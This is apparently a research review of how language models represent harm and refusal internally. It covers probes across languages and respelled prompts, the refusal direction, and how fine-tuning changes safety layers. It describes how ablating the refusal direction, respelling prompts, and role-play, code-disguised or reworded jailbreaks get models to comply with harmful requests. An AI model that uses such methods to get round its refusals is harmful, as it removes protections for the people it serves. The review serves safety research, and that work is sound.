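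Translating a harmful prompt can shift its hidden state. In *Low-Resource Safety Failures Are Action Failures, Not Representation Failures*, Aziz, Hanif and Koto (2026) studied three aligned models in 23 languages. They subtracted the average hidden state of harmless prompts from that of harmful ones in ten widely used languages, then scored prompts in the other languages along the resulting direction. Harmful prompts scored lower in languages with little text online, such as Swahili and Khmer, than in widely used languages. They still mostly ranked above harmless prompts in the same language, with an AUC above 0.85 in most languages.

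A score cutoff chosen on the widely used languages often worked badly on the others, especially in Qwen and Llama. One or two harmful and harmless examples in the new language were often enough to find a better cutoff. Aziz and colleagues took their Llama-3.1-8B scores from layer 10. Their results show that a change of language can shift scores in a model of this family, but not what happens in layers 24–32.

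Oppong, Sahil and colleagues (2026), in *The Illusion of Cross-Lingual Safety in Low-Resource Languages*, measured the offset of a language separately from the difference between its harmful and harmless prompts. They worked with Amharic, Hausa, Swahili and Twi. For each language, they took the same difference between the harmful and harmless averages as a vector r. An offset that affects all prompts in a language cancels out in this subtraction. They then calculated how much of the English difference survived:

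share retained = (r_English · r_language) / (r_English · r_English).

In Llama, Swahili prompts had negative scores along the English direction, as in the shifted case above. But the difference between harmful and harmless prompts in Swahili still pointed partly the same way as in English, with a cosine similarity of 0.46 at layer 16 (1 means the same direction, and 0 means unrelated). It retained 27% of the English difference. For the other three languages, the similarity was between −0.15 and 0.12, so the English direction had little to do with harm in them. Their scores also became more negative in the later layers. An offset and a real loss of transfer can therefore occur together in one model.

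Oppong and colleagues' work also suggests a simple control for Aswal and Jaiswal's experiment, which is to subtract the average perturbed hidden state from each perturbed hidden state, and the average English one from each English one. In the worked example, this turns scores of −1 and −5 back into +2 and −2. If transfer then recovers, a shift caused the failure.

A change in accuracy can misrepresent a change in ranking even in less extreme cases. *Prompted to Discriminate* (2026) found that a new prompting method improved probes on Gemma by 2.7 to 3.2 points in AUC but only 1.8 to 2.8 points in accuracy at a fixed threshold. It recommends comparing probes with measures that don't depend on a threshold.

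A shift could still weaken a model's safety. If the later layers trigger a refusal only when some internal score passes a fixed level, a shift that pushes the score below that level would prevent refusals even though the model still ranks the requests correctly. The fault would then be in how the model uses the information.

### What the probes learned to recognise

Aswal and Jaiswal report that probes reach an accuracy of about 0.99 on English prompts across all layers, but the result calls for caution because it includes the embedding layer. At that layer, the model has not yet related any word to another, so the averaged vector depends only on which tokens a prompt contains and how often. A probe that is nearly perfect there must be relying on vocabulary. The harmful prompts came from three benchmarks of hazardous questions and the harmless ones from Dolly, so the probe may only have learned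 which words are typical of each dataset.

When testing a text filter, the researchers used GPT-2, an older language model, to measure each dataset's perplexity, which is higher for less predictable text. Harmful and harmless prompts had similar perplexity in English (23 and 26) and in perturbed form (420 and 440). A probe therefore can't have separated harmful from harmless prompts by how unusual the text looked, but it could still have used their subjects and vocabulary.

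The choice of harmless prompts strongly affects how well probes transfer between languages. In *Hard Negatives Reveal What Easy Negatives Hide*, Balani and Panda (2026) trained probes on English prompts and tested them on translations into nine languages. In the easy condition, the harmless prompts were unrelated everyday instructions. In the hard condition, the prompts came from XSTest, a benchmark of safe requests that resemble unsafe ones, along with unsafe requests written as contrasts.

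The table gives the AUC in Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct for four of the languages.

| Language | Easy harmless prompts | Hard harmless prompts |
|---|---|---|
| French | 1.000 | 0.993 |
| Hindi | 1.000 | 0.931 |
| Swahili | 0.991 | 0.786 |
| Amharic | 0.977 | 0.561 |

The probes seemed to transfer almost perfectly to every language with easy prompts, but the probe for Amharic performed close to chance with hard ones. Even a classifier given only prompt length reached an AUC of 0.688 in the easy condition and 0.534 in the hard one. Balani and Panda therefore argue that the high AUC in Aziz and colleagues' study doesn't prove that information about harm survives translation, because that study, like the easy condition, used clearly harmless prompts.

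The comparison uses the best layer for English in each condition, layer 13 of 28 for easy prompts and layer 23 for hard ones. Part of the drop may therefore come from probing a later layer, where languages may have less in common. The paper also describes XSTest's 200 contrast prompts as both harmful and safe, although they were written as unsafe requests. Results for both conditions at the same layer would show how much the harmless prompts contribute to the drop.

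*The Entanglement Wall* (Schwarz, 2026) kept the language constant and matched the topics. It tested probes on five models, including two variants that other developers had modified to refuse less. The probes had an AUC of at least 0.996 on a broad mix of harmful and harmless requests. On 70 pairs of harmful and legitimate requests about the same topic, the AUC fell to between 0.701 and 0.860. The original thresholds still caught at least 94% of the harmful requests, but they also flagged 69% to 99% of the legitimate ones. Choosing new thresholds on some of the pairs and testing them on the rest still left an average error of 23% to 33%, so badly placed thresholds explain only part of the error.

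Schwarz also trained classifiers on the words and letter sequences of the prompts, without any hidden states, and these lost accuracy on the matched pairs too. A classifier can therefore fail to transfer because of its training prompts alone, even if the model processes both kinds of test prompt in the same way. In the three models where Schwarz trained new probes on matched pairs, the probes separated harmful from legitimate requests, so the hidden states contained information that the original probes had missed.

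A similar text-only classifier would be a useful control for Aswal and Jaiswal's experiment. If it also reached about 0.99 on English prompts, the probe's score there would not be evidence that the model represents harm. A stronger control would replace the Dolly prompts with harmless requests on the same subjects, as Li and colleagues did, and respell both classes by the same method. In the original experiment, people respelled the harmful prompts by hand and a model converted the harmless ones, so the two classes may also differ in how they are misspelled.

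The prompts are the same at every layer, so differences between the datasets don't by themselves explain why transfer fails after layer 17. But they do affect how to interpret the good transfer in layers 7–17, which may show only that the model recognises the subject of a respelled prompt. That would support claim A, but showing that the model also recognises the harm would require matched prompts.

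### What a linear probe can show

A probe can learn a pattern that plays no part in the model's processing. Hewitt and Liang (2019), in *Designing and Interpreting Probes with Control Tasks*, proposed a check for this. They gave each word a random label, trained a probe to predict the labels, and compared its accuracy with that of a probe for a real linguistic property. If a probe learns the random labels nearly as well, its success on the real property may be due more to its own capacity to learn than to what the model represents.

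Aswal and Jaiswal's English probes worked on prompts outside their training data, so they did not just memorise labels. But each probe had only about 740 training prompts, while each hidden state in Llama-3-8B has 4,096 numbers. With so few examples, many different choices of w separate the English prompts equally well, and they may give very different results on perturbed prompts. Random labels alone would not be enough to test for this. Aswal and Jaiswal could check it by fitting many probes at each layer, on different samples of the English prompts, and reporting how much the results on perturbed prompts vary.

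The fitting method can also create differences between layers. Balani and Panda found that regularisation, the penalty that keeps the weights small, behaved erratically from layer to layer unless they first rescaled the hidden states. Aswal and Jaiswal don't describe any rescaling, so some of the late decline could come from how the probes were fitted. Refitting the probes on rescaled hidden states would test this.

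A more useful control for claim B would probe a property unrelated to safety. Researchers could train probes to distinguish English questions about science from questions about history, then test them on respelled versions. If these probes also transferred less well after layer 17, the decline would reflect a general change in how the model represents perturbed text. If only the harm probes failed, the case for a divergence specific to safety would be much stronger.

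Different hidden states can also support the same behaviour. *Deep Minds and Shallow Probes* (Lee and Kondor, 2026) proves that, under some technical conditions, if two models give identical output scores for every input, their final hidden states differ only by an invertible linear change of coordinates. If h is the final hidden state in one model, the other has Ah for some invertible matrix A. A probe that works on the first model could then fail on the second, even though no information is missing and a probe with suitably changed weights would give exactly the same scores.

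Lee and Kondor's theorem concerns two models, and the result is different for two inputs to the same model. A model computes its output scores by multiplying the final hidden state h (in Llama, the state after a final rescaling step) by a fixed matrix Λ. If two inputs produce the same output scores, then Λh₁ = Λh₂, and if Λ gives different scores for different hidden states, then h₁ = h₂. A single model therefore cannot represent the same prediction with two different final hidden states. If a probe at the last layer gives two inputs different scores, the model is making different predictions for them, and the difference may simply reflect the missing refusal.

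### Language and the late layers

Aswal and Jaiswal's perturbed prompts differ from the English ones in language as well as spelling. The researchers also had Hindi–English versions with standard spelling, but they published the transfer curve only for the respelled ones. Mixing the languages raised harmful compliance even without respelling, so it may well affect the hidden states too. Transfer curves for Hindi–English in standard spelling and for respelled English would separate the effects of language and spelling. If transfer also failed in the late layers for Hindi–English in standard spelling, respelling could not be the only cause of the decline.

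The late layers would probably differ between the languages even if the model had never had any safety training. A language model predicts the next token at every position, including inside the prompt. In an English prompt, the late layers mostly encode predictions of more English tokens. In a Hindi–English prompt, they often encode predictions of parts of Hindi words. Aswal and Jaiswal averaged the hidden states over all the tokens of a prompt, so these predictions make up much of what their late-layer probes measured, whether or not the request was harmful.

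*Do Llamas Work in English?* (2024) describes a related pattern in pre-trained Llama 2 models. When a prompt called for a word in another language, the middle layers favoured the English word with the same meaning, and the last layers switched to the language of the prompt. Pre-training alone can therefore produce representations that are similar across languages in the middle layers and specific to each language in the late layers.

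*When Safety Speaks a Language* (2026) compared features associated with harm across several languages, without respelling. In Llama and Gemma, the languages shared few of these features in the early layers and the most in the middle layers. In Llama's late layers, the overlap was low again, with any two languages sharing at most 8.1% of the features that either used. This rise and fall resembles Aswal and Jaiswal's curve, which suggests that a change of language could produce much of that curve.

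However, features associated with harmless requests remained more widely shared than harm features in Llama's late layers. This is some evidence that the late divergence affects harm more than other content, as claim B requires. In Qwen, by contrast, the overlap was highest in the late layers, so Llama's critical layer may have no counterpart in Qwen.

Balani and Panda's results for Hindi raise further doubts about whether information about harm disappears in the late layers. At layer 23 of 28 in Qwen2.5-7B, their English probe still had an AUC of 0.931 on Hindi prompts, even with hard harmless prompts. Qwen's tokenizer had split these prompts into more than five tokens per English word, so heavy fragmentation does not necessarily stop a probe from ranking harmful prompts above harmless ones. Relative to the number of layers, layer 23 in Qwen is about as deep as layer 26 in Llama-3-8B, where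 Aswal and Jaiswal's probes had an accuracy of about 0.50. A shifted decision threshold could explain the contrast, but so could the different model, the phonetic spelling or the choice of tokens (Balani and Panda used only the last token of each prompt).

Which token is probed can affect the result considerably. *Do Thinking Tokens Help with Safety?* (2026) trained probes to predict whether models that reason before answering would refuse or comply. The signal was weak over most of the prompt and rose sharply near its end. Averaging over all tokens would dilute such a signal, perhaps especially if respelling adds tokens.

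*Before the Last Token* (2026) found prompts in which a probe detected a harmful request at earlier tokens but missed it at the last one. Taking the highest score at any position caught every harmful prompt in the test, but also flagged every prompt from XSTest. Since no single position is reliable, a convincing version of Aswal and Jaiswal's experiment would report the transfer curve for both the last token and the average. If the decline appeared only in the average, it would probably reflect predictions about the text of the prompt.

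Perturbed inputs might also go through the same processing stages as canonical ones, but a few layers later. *Is Refusal Direction Universal across Low-Resourced Languages?* (2026) mentions a "layer-shifted alignment" between languages in Qwen2.5-14B, though it notes that this may be specific to the one model it tested. Comparing the two forms only at the same layer would make a delay look like a divergence. Testing each English probe on the hidden states of perturbed inputs at neighbouring layers would detect a delay.

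None of these tests can show whether safety fine-tuning caused the late decline, because neither group probed a model that hadn't had it. The "base" model in Aswal and Jaiswal's figure is the unmodified Llama-3-8B-Instruct, which had already been through Meta's safety training. Their "aligned" model is the same one after they trained it further, which largely restored probe transfer in the late layers. Meta has released the pre-trained Llama-3-8B, so researchers could make the comparison that claim D requires by fitting new English probes to it and testing them on the same perturbed prompts.

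## What safety fine-tuning changes inside a pre-trained model

Most comparisons of models before and after safety fine-tuning use standard text, so they do not directly test claim D, that this training makes the representations of canonical and perturbed inputs diverge. They can still show whether a model recognises harm before safety fine-tuning and what the training adds.

### Recognising harm before safety training

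Pre-trained models already hold information that separates harmful text from harmless text. In *Safe-Unsafe Concept Separation Emerges from a Single Direction*, Ermellino, Malandri and colleagues (2026) trained linear probes on eight models without changing the models' weights. Three (Llama-3.2-1B, Llama-3.2-3B and Qwen2-1.5B) are pre-trained text generators, and one is a chat model. The other four are encoders such as BERT, which turn text into vectors but don't write answers, so nobody trained them to refuse.

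For each subject area, the researchers used 500 labelled texts to find, at every layer, the direction that best separated safe from unsafe texts. They used another 100 texts to pick the layer with the clearest separation, then trained a probe at that layer. The table gives F1 scores for BERT and Llama-3.2-3B, averaged over two kinds of linear classifier. F1 combines the share of flagged texts that are unsafe with the share of unsafe texts that the probe flags, and a perfect probe scores 1.

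| Type of text | BERT | Llama-3.2-3B |
|---|---|---|
| Finance | 0.955 | 0.990 |
| Law | 0.909 | 0.979 |
| Computer code | 0.752 | 0.964 |
| Social media messages | 0.716 | 0.794 |
| Implicit hate speech | 0.688 | 0.744 |

Llama's scores on finance, law and code show that a model can represent many kinds of harm without safety fine-tuning. But BERT, a much older and smaller model, scores nearly as high on finance and law, so the unsafe texts in those areas may be easy to pick out by vocabulary alone. Implicit hate speech is a harder test because it avoids openly abusive words. Neither model's F1 on it is much above 0.67, which is what a classifier that flags everything would get if half of the test texts were hateful. Pre-trained models of these sizes seem to recognise obvious harm far better than subtle harm.

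Ermellino and colleagues also trained a separate probe for each of 16 languages other than English. Logistic regression probes on Llama-3.2-3B scored between 0.750 (Arabic) and 0.835 (German), with 0.771 for Hindi. The pre-trained model therefore represents harm in Hindi to some extent, but Claim D depends on whether an English probe transfers to Hindi, which training a probe on Hindi doesn't test.

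Ermellino and colleagues also argue that the probe's direction has a causal role in the model's behaviour, but their test doesn't establish this. They subtracted a multiple of the direction from the hidden states of unsafe texts, then gave the altered states back to the same probe. If ŵ is the probe's weight vector w scaled to length 1, and α is the strength of the intervention, the new score is

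w·(h − αŵ) + b = (w·h + b) − α‖w‖,

which must fall as α rises, whatever the model does with the direction. Nearly every text switched from "unsafe" to "safe", as the algebra guarantees. A causal test would have to look at what the model writes.

*Interpretable Safety Alignment via SAE-Constructed Low-Rank Subspace Adaptation* provides behavioural evidence by comparing pre-trained and aligned versions of three models on requests from a dataset in which people tried to provoke harmful answers. It also tests the pre-trained versions with safety instructions added to the prompt. The table shows the percentage of answers that a judging model rated as safe.

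| Model | Pre-trained | Pre-trained, with safety instructions | Aligned by the developer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma-2-2B | 52.8% | 88.0% | 94.6% |
| Gemma-2-9B | 57.6% | 94.2% | 98.2% |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 62.0% | 90.6% | 97.8% |

Instructions closed most of the gap between the pre-trained and aligned models without any change to the weights. The pre-trained models must therefore have already been able to connect harmful requests with safe answers to a considerable extent. Some of the improvement may have come about because the answers became less useful in general, since evasive or incoherent answers can also count as safe. The instructions lowered Llama's average score on ordinary tasks from 0.674 to 0.545, which supports this suspicion.

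If pre-training supplies much of the ability to recognise harm, safety fine-tuning may mainly teach the model how to reply when it recognises harm. Zhang, Abdullah and colleagues (2026), in *When Safety Becomes An Outlier*, fine-tuned the pre-trained Llama-3-8B on a mixture of harmful and harmless requests. In one run they paired every harmful request with a single fixed refusal, and in another with a single unrelated sentence. After about 100 training steps, the model in each run answered harmful requests with the sentence it was trained on, almost word for word, even when the requests were not in the training data.

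Such quick learning would be expected if the model could already tell harmful requests from harmless ones. However, the learning curves track only harmful requests, so the model may also have started giving the sentence in reply to harmless ones.

The refusals were also easy to lose. After Zhang and colleagues trained Llama on fixed refusals, it gave harmful answers to 42% of test requests, and training it further on 10,000 harmless examples raised this to 80%. With refusals that explained what was wrong with each request, the rate rose from 35% to 61%. The wording of the refusals in the safety data therefore affects how well they last, although neither kind lasted well.

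### The refusal direction

The best-known account of refusal in aligned models involves a single direction in hidden-state space. In *Refusal in Language Models Is Mediated by a Single Direction*, Arditi and colleagues (2024) compared hidden states for harmful and harmless instructions. According to *HARC* (Chua, Wu and colleagues, 2026), they took the hidden states at a token between the user's instruction and the model's answer, then subtracted the average for harmless prompts from the average for harmful ones. They scaled the result to length 1 to get the refusal direction r.

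Arditi and colleagues then removed this direction from the model's hidden states during a run:

h′ = h − (h·r)r.

The product h·r measures how far the hidden state extends along r, and the subtraction sets that part to zero and leaves the rest unchanged. With that part removed, the aligned models stopped refusing harmful requests. Adding the direction to the hidden states of harmless prompts made the models refuse them. These experiments changed the hidden states and observed how the models' answers changed, so they are much better evidence that the direction causes refusal than a probe's accuracy is.

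These findings don't show whether safety fine-tuning created the refusal direction or strengthened one that already existed from pre-training. Pre-trained models do have some ability to refuse. Zhang and colleagues cite work by Kissane and colleagues (2024) in which pre-trained models showed refusal-like behaviour before any alignment, and Qi and colleagues found that a pre-trained Llama 2 usually continued a refusal when given its opening words.

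Refusal may also involve more than one direction. In *The Hidden Dimensions of LLM Alignment*, Pan, Liu and colleagues (2025) gave Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct extra training to refuse jailbreaks, which are prompts designed to get round refusals. They then examined the directions in which this training moved the hidden states. Several of these directions predicted refusals well even though they were almost at right angles to the usual refusal direction, which is calculated as a difference of averages. Pan and colleagues suggest that the usual direction combines several separate features. One of the smaller directions responded to words that frame a request as fictional or hypothetical.

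### Recognising harm without refusing

A difference between harmful and harmless prompts could reflect either the harm in the request or the model's decision to refuse it. According to Chua and colleagues, Zhao and colleagues (2025) separated the two by taking the difference at two token positions. They found that the direction at the last token of the user's instruction represents harmfulness, while the direction at the later token that Arditi and colleagues had used represents refusal.

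Chua and colleagues measured the cosine similarity between the harm and refusal directions in Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct. It was highest around layer 12 and fell in layers 20–28, so a prompt can score high for harm and low for refusal in those late layers.

Because the two directions come from different tokens, some of the disagreement between them could reflect position rather than meaning. One way to check this is to compare them with directions from the model's answers. At layer 27, the harmfulness directions from the prompt and the answer were aligned, as were the two refusal directions. Harmfulness and refusal were almost unrelated at either position, which suggests that the late layers represent them separately.

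The researchers also examined successful jailbreaks at layer 27, and found that different kinds affected the two signals differently:

- Role-play prompts scored high for harm but low for refusal.
- Harmful requests disguised as computer code scored low for both.
- Reworded requests scored low for harm but high for refusal, and the model still complied.

The reworded requests are hard to reconcile with any simple account in which a high score along the refusal direction produces a refusal. The code-like requests are the most relevant to perturbed inputs because their form is unusual. Their low harm score suggests that an unusual form can prevent a model from detecting harm. But disguising a request as code changes far more than its spelling, so this may not hold for respelled requests.

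During the answer, the harm signal returned strongly for the role-play and reworded requests, and more weakly for the code-like ones. *Any-Depth Alignment* had found a similar signal in models while they continued a harmful answer. The signal apparently comes too late to change the answer, and Chua and colleagues designed a training method to link the signal to refusal.

Later training can also weaken refusals while leaving a model's recognition of harmful requests intact. In *Mitigating Reasoning-Induced Misalignment via Safety-Direction Penalty*, Zhu, Zhao and colleagues (2026) fine-tuned two aligned models, Qwen2.5-3B-Instruct and Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, on 10,000 examples of worked reasoning in mathematics, code and general problems, none of which contained harmful material. The share of harmful requests fulfilled rose from 10.0% to 20.3% in the 3B model and from 13.3% to 25.3% in the 7B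 model.

The researchers trained two probes on the hidden states. A harm-perception probe classified requests as harmful or harmless, and a safety-decision probe predicted whether the model would refuse or comply. After the reasoning training, the harm-perception probe still reached an accuracy of 0.98 in both models. Before that training, the safety-decision probe did better in some middle-to-late layers than always guessing the more common outcome. Afterward, it no longer did so at any layer.

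Even after the training, the 7B model left about three quarters of the harmful requests unfulfilled, so Zhu and colleagues overstate their result when they conclude that the models still recognise harm but no longer act on it. The safety-decision probe shows only that a weighted sum of the hidden states no longer predicted which requests the model would refuse.

The change could also come from the training data, which taught the models to write out long reasoning before they answer. The decision to refuse may now form during that reasoning. A probe that reads hidden states from before the reasoning would then fail, even if the model uses its recognition of harm later. The pattern Zhu and colleagues reported, in which safety declined but reasoning was preserved, did not appear in their two runs with a 14B Qwen model, or in Gemma and Ministral models about the same size as the 3B Qwen model.

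A difference in method may explain why these results seem to conflict with those of Aswal and Jaiswal, whose harm probes failed on respelled prompts in the late layers. Aswal and Jaiswal applied English probes without retraining them, whereas Zhu and colleagues trained probes on the fine-tuned models' own hidden states. If a new harm probe also reached 0.98 on respelled prompts in layers 24–32, that would suggest that the model still represents harm in those prompts but that this does not lead to refusal, as in Zhu and colleagues' case.

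### Which layers change

Several groups have tried to locate safety in particular layers. Shen Li and colleagues (2025) proposed that aligned models have "safety layers", a short run of adjacent layers mainly responsible for distinguishing harmful requests from harmless ones. Zhang and colleagues report that freezing these layers during later fine-tuning largely preserved safety. Pan and colleagues place them in the early-to-middle part of the model, while Giordani (2025), in *Re-Emergent Misalignment*, refers to middle layers.

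Zhu and colleagues looked for the layers where reasoning training affected harmful requests in particular. They used centred kernel alignment (CKA), a measure that compares two sets of hidden states for the same prompts and is high when prompts that resemble each other in one set also do so in the other. For each layer they calculated

r = (CKA distance on harmful prompts) / (CKA distance on harmless prompts),

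where each distance compares the hidden states before and after training. A ratio above 1 means that training rearranged the harmful prompts more than the harmless ones.

In the 7B model, the ratio peaked in layers 15–19 of 28, at 1.25 to 1.50. In layers 21–27 it was below 1, so training changed the representations of harmless prompts more than those of harmful ones there. In the 3B model, the ratio peaked in layers 20–26 of 36 and reached 2.27 at layer 23. Both peaks begin a little past the middle of the model.

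The researchers then measured how far training had moved the hidden states along a direction that separates refusals from compliance. In the 7B model, the hidden states had moved away from refusal at every layer in the peak. In the 3B model, they had moved towards refusal at some layers and away from it at others, with an average near zero, yet harmful answers had increased almost as much as in the 7B model. This movement could explain the weaker refusals in the 7B model, but not in the 3B model.

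Giordani made one of the few comparisons that include a pre-trained model. He used three versions of Qwen2.5-Coder-32B: the pre-trained model, the aligned model, and a version of the aligned model that had learned to write insecure code. Training on insecure code can make a model give harmful answers on unrelated subjects. At each layer, Giordani took the direction

v = (average hidden state of the aligned model) − (average hidden state of the pre-trained model)

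and measured how far each model's hidden states extended along it. In early layers, the insecure-code model resembled the aligned one. In deeper layers it gradually moved back towards the pre-trained model. Giordani concludes that training on insecure code wears away earlier alignment rather than creating something new.

The direction v includes everything that instruction training changed, such as the format of answers as well as safety. Giordani also measured it on examples of insecure code, which the third model had learned to write. The drift might therefore mean only that insecure code is a likely continuation for this model, as it is for the pre-trained one. Repeating the measurement on ordinary harmful requests would help settle this.

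*Interpretable Safety Alignment via SAE-Constructed Low-Rank Subspace Adaptation* found a near-complete separation between safe and unsafe responses in Gemma-2-2B using a sparse autoencoder, a network that represents a hidden state as a long list of features, only a few of which are active at once. The method starts from a pre-trained model, so this separation apparently exists before safety fine-tuning. If so, it shows where pre-training represents the difference between safe and unsafe text rather than where safety fine-tuning changed the model.

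The same experiments cast doubt on how much the choice of layer matters. When the researchers trained Gemma-2-2B to be safe using features from layer 15 alone, 95.4% of its answers were safe. Using layer 5 alone gave the same figure, even though safe and unsafe responses had hardly separated there, and using layer 20 alone gave 96.2%. The researchers judged the separation from a two-dimensional plot, which could miss differences along other dimensions, so layer 5 may hold more information than the plot shows.

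Pan and colleagues measured how varied the changes from safety training were at each layer. They fitted a linear map from the hidden states before training to those after it,

h_after ≈ W h_before + b,

and counted how many independent directions were needed to account for most of the difference between W and a map that changes nothing. When the training used worked examples of refusals, one direction was enough in each of the first 10 layers. The number peaked around layer 20 of 32 and fell back to one in the last layer. With direct preference optimisation, it kept rising to the last layer. Even in one model, then, the pattern depends on the training method.

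Pan and colleagues take the low count in the early layers as a sign that safety training added no new directions there. But the count doesn't reflect the size of the changes. A large shift along one direction still counts as one, so training might have altered the early layers considerably. The model was also already aligned before the experiment, so the results show the effect of extra safety training rather than that of the original safety training.

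| Source | Model | Measure | Layers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Zhu and colleagues | Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct | Change on harmful relative to harmless prompts after reasoning training (CKA) | Peak at 15–19 of 28 |
| Zhu and colleagues | Qwen2.5-3B-Instruct | The same | Peak at 20–26 of 36 |
| Giordani | Qwen2.5-Coder-32B | Position between the pre-trained and aligned models | Drift in the deeper layers |
| *Interpretable Safety Alignment* | Gemma-2-2B | Separation of safe and unsafe responses (sparse autoencoder) | Clearest at 15–23 of 26 |
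| Pan and colleagues | Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct | Variety of changes in extra safety training with worked examples | Peak near 20 of 32 |
| Chua and colleagues | Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct | Angle between the harmfulness and refusal directions | Far apart at 20–28 of 32 |

Most of these results are in the middle-to-late layers of the model. Aswal and Jaiswal's critical layer, 17 of 32, is in or just before this region. But the region covers up to half of a model, so results within it may have different causes.

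The measures can disagree even on a single model. Suppose that safety training adds the same vector to the hidden state of every harmful prompt at layer 18. A projection onto that vector would show a large change. The CKA distance on harmful prompts would be zero, because CKA subtracts the average hidden state, which removes the shift. A measure of how well safe and unsafe responses separate might hardly change if it was already high before training.

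A difference in hidden states can also show up several layers after the weight change that caused it. Each layer passes its output to the next, so if fine-tuning changes the weights in layer 8, its effect can grow until it is clear in the hidden states at layer 20. Measuring hidden states alone therefore can't show which weights safety fine-tuning changed.

### Whether safety is separate from other learning

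The search for safety layers or directions assumes that researchers can separate the effects of safety training from those of other training. Ponkshe, Shah and colleagues (2025) tested this in *Safety Subspaces Are Not Linearly Distinct*, using pre-trained and aligned versions of five Llama and Qwen models. They subtracted the pre-trained weights from the aligned weights and found the main directions of the difference. They then fine-tuned the aligned models on either mathematics problems or harmful answers, and kept only the part of each weight change along those directions.

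The directions preserved more of both the improvement in mathematics and the increase in harmful answers than the same number of random directions did. This suggests that they are not specific to safety, since safety-specific directions should matter much more for the harmful training than for the mathematics.

In another experiment, the researchers trained the models on data in which a fifth of the examples were harmful, then removed the part of the weight change that lay along the alignment directions. The models became less harmful, but their mathematics scores also fell. When the researchers repeated the weight experiments one layer at a time, they found no layer where one effect occurred without the other.

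The weight changes from mathematics and harmful training also overlapped more than those from harmful training and alignment, even though alignment and harmful training push safety in opposite ways and so might be expected to change the same directions. Part of the overlap between mathematics and harmful training may come from the method, because both runs started from the same aligned weights. But the researchers also fine-tuned the pre-trained models only on safe answers to sensitive questions, and the resulting safety changes overlapped more with the mathematics changes than with the harmful ones. This is hard to reconcile with a region of the weights reserved for safety.

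Ponkshe and colleagues extend their conclusion to hidden states. The main directions of variation for mathematics prompts overlapped with those for harmful prompts, sometimes by more than the directions for two sets of harmful prompts overlapped with each other. They conclude that safety is not linearly separable, which appears to contradict Zhu and colleagues, whose harm probes reached an accuracy of 0.98.

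The two findings are compatible, because a probe can use a direction that accounts for little of the variation. For example, hidden states might have only two coordinates. The first ranges from −100 to 100 for harmful and harmless prompts alike, while the second is 1 for every harmful prompt and −1 for every harmless one. Nearly all the variation is in the first coordinate, so the main directions of the two groups coincide. A probe that reads the second coordinate would still classify every prompt correctly. Overlap between the main directions therefore doesn't show that a model lacks a separate signal for harm.

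The results for the weights are stronger evidence against the idea that safety fine-tuning adds a distinct component to a few late layers. In *Probing the Safety Robustness of LLMs in Latent Space*, Gu, Huang and colleagues (2026) also report that the position of the layer most vulnerable to small changes in hidden states is not fixed and shifts after a model is trained to be more robust.

If safety training and general instruction training change mostly the same parts of a model, comparing the pre-trained Llama-3-8B with Meta's aligned version would not be enough to test the strong form of claim D, because any difference in probe transfer could come from learning to follow instructions. Researchers would need to train a third version on harmless instructions alone, and could then safety fine-tune it in standard spelling. If English probes worked on respelled prompts in the late layers until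 the safety fine-tuning, that fine-tuning would be the likely cause of the divergence. If the probes already failed in the pre-trained model, only the weaker form of the claim could hold.

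## Tracing refusal with attribution and activation patching

Claim C is that the divergence in hidden states causes the missing refusals. Probes can't test this, because they read hidden states without changing them. Researchers have come closer to testing it with two methods that don't require retraining the model. Input attribution estimates how much each word in a prompt contributes to a refusal. Activation patching copies hidden states from a run in which the model refuses into one in which it doesn't, to see whether the refusal returns.

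### Which words drive a refusal

Aswal and Jaiswal applied integrated gradients, an attribution method that Sundararajan, Taly and Yan introduced in 2017, to Llama-3-8B-Instruct. The method starts from a neutral input x′ and moves in small steps towards the real prompt x. At each step, it measures how strongly the model's score for a refusal, F, responds to a small change in each token's vector. The attribution of token i is

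Aᵢ = (xᵢ − x′ᵢ) · (average gradient of F with respect to xᵢ along the path).

The token attributions add up to F(x) − F(x′), so each one is that token's share of the total push towards refusal. The same calculation works on hidden states at later layers. Aswal and Jaiswal ran it at the embedding layer and at layers 1, 8 and 16, using a refusal that typically began "I cannot provide".

Aswal and Jaiswal's example prompt concerns hate speech and discrimination. In English, "hate" and "speech" had high attributions up to layer 16, and "discrimination" up to layer 8. The Hindi–English version in standard spelling gave similar results. In the respelled version, the tokenizer split the word for "hate" into two fragments and the word for "discrimination" into five, and the sensitive words lost their influence on the refusal. Aswal and Jaiswal report similar patterns in other prompts but give no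 averages.

They also chose only prompts that showed the effect. Each had drawn harmful answers at most a third of the time in standard Hindi–English and at least half the time when respelled. Respelling had therefore already weakened the push towards refusal in every prompt they examined, so some of the attributions had to be lower unless they were rescaled. The new finding is that the loss fell on the sensitive words. Running the analysis on respelled prompts that the model still refused would show whether those words keep their influence in such cases.

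The plot could exaggerate the loss because it leaves out every token with an attribution between −0.20 and 0.20. If a word has an attribution of 0.50 as a single token but is split into five fragments with 0.10 each, it disappears from the plot although its total attribution is unchanged. Adding up the attributions of each word's fragments would avoid this.

The example also replaces "discrimination" and several neutral words elsewhere in the prompt with Hindi words, so it changes more than spelling. "Speech" kept its standard spelling and still lost influence, so fragmentation of the word itself can't be the reason. The reason may be that the model no longer connected it with the word before it.

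Li, Wu and Liu provide better evidence that sensitive words matter, because they changed the words and observed the result. They altered one word in each of 200 harmful prompts, either safety-related or neutral, and allowed the same number of attempts for both. Altering a safety-related word removed the refusal from 40.9% of Llama-3.1-8B's answers, compared with 13.3% for a neutral word. The difference was 16 to 28 percentage points across the six models they tested. When a judging model checked whether the answers were harmful, safety-related words still had the larger effect in four of the six.

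Neither result shows where in the model the influence is lost. An attribution at the embedding layer reflects everything between that layer and the output, so a failure in either layer 5 or layer 25 could lower it.

### The logit gap

To follow a refusal through the layers, Li, Wu and Liu needed a number that they could calculate without generating a whole answer. They used the logit gap at the first output token:

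gap = (highest score of a refusal word) − (highest score of a compliance word).

The refusal words include "I", "Sorry" and "Unfortunately", and the compliance words include "Sure" and "Here". Suppose a model gives "I" a score of 14, "Sorry" 11, "Here" 10 and "Sure" 9. The gap between the highest-scoring refusal word and the highest-scoring compliance word is 14 − 10 = +4. The ratio of two words' probabilities is e raised to the difference in their scores, so "I" is about 55 times as likely as "Here". If an altered prompt lowers "I" to 9 and "Sorry" to 7 and raises "Here" to 12, the gap becomes 9 − 12 = −3, and "Here" is about 20 times as likely as "I".

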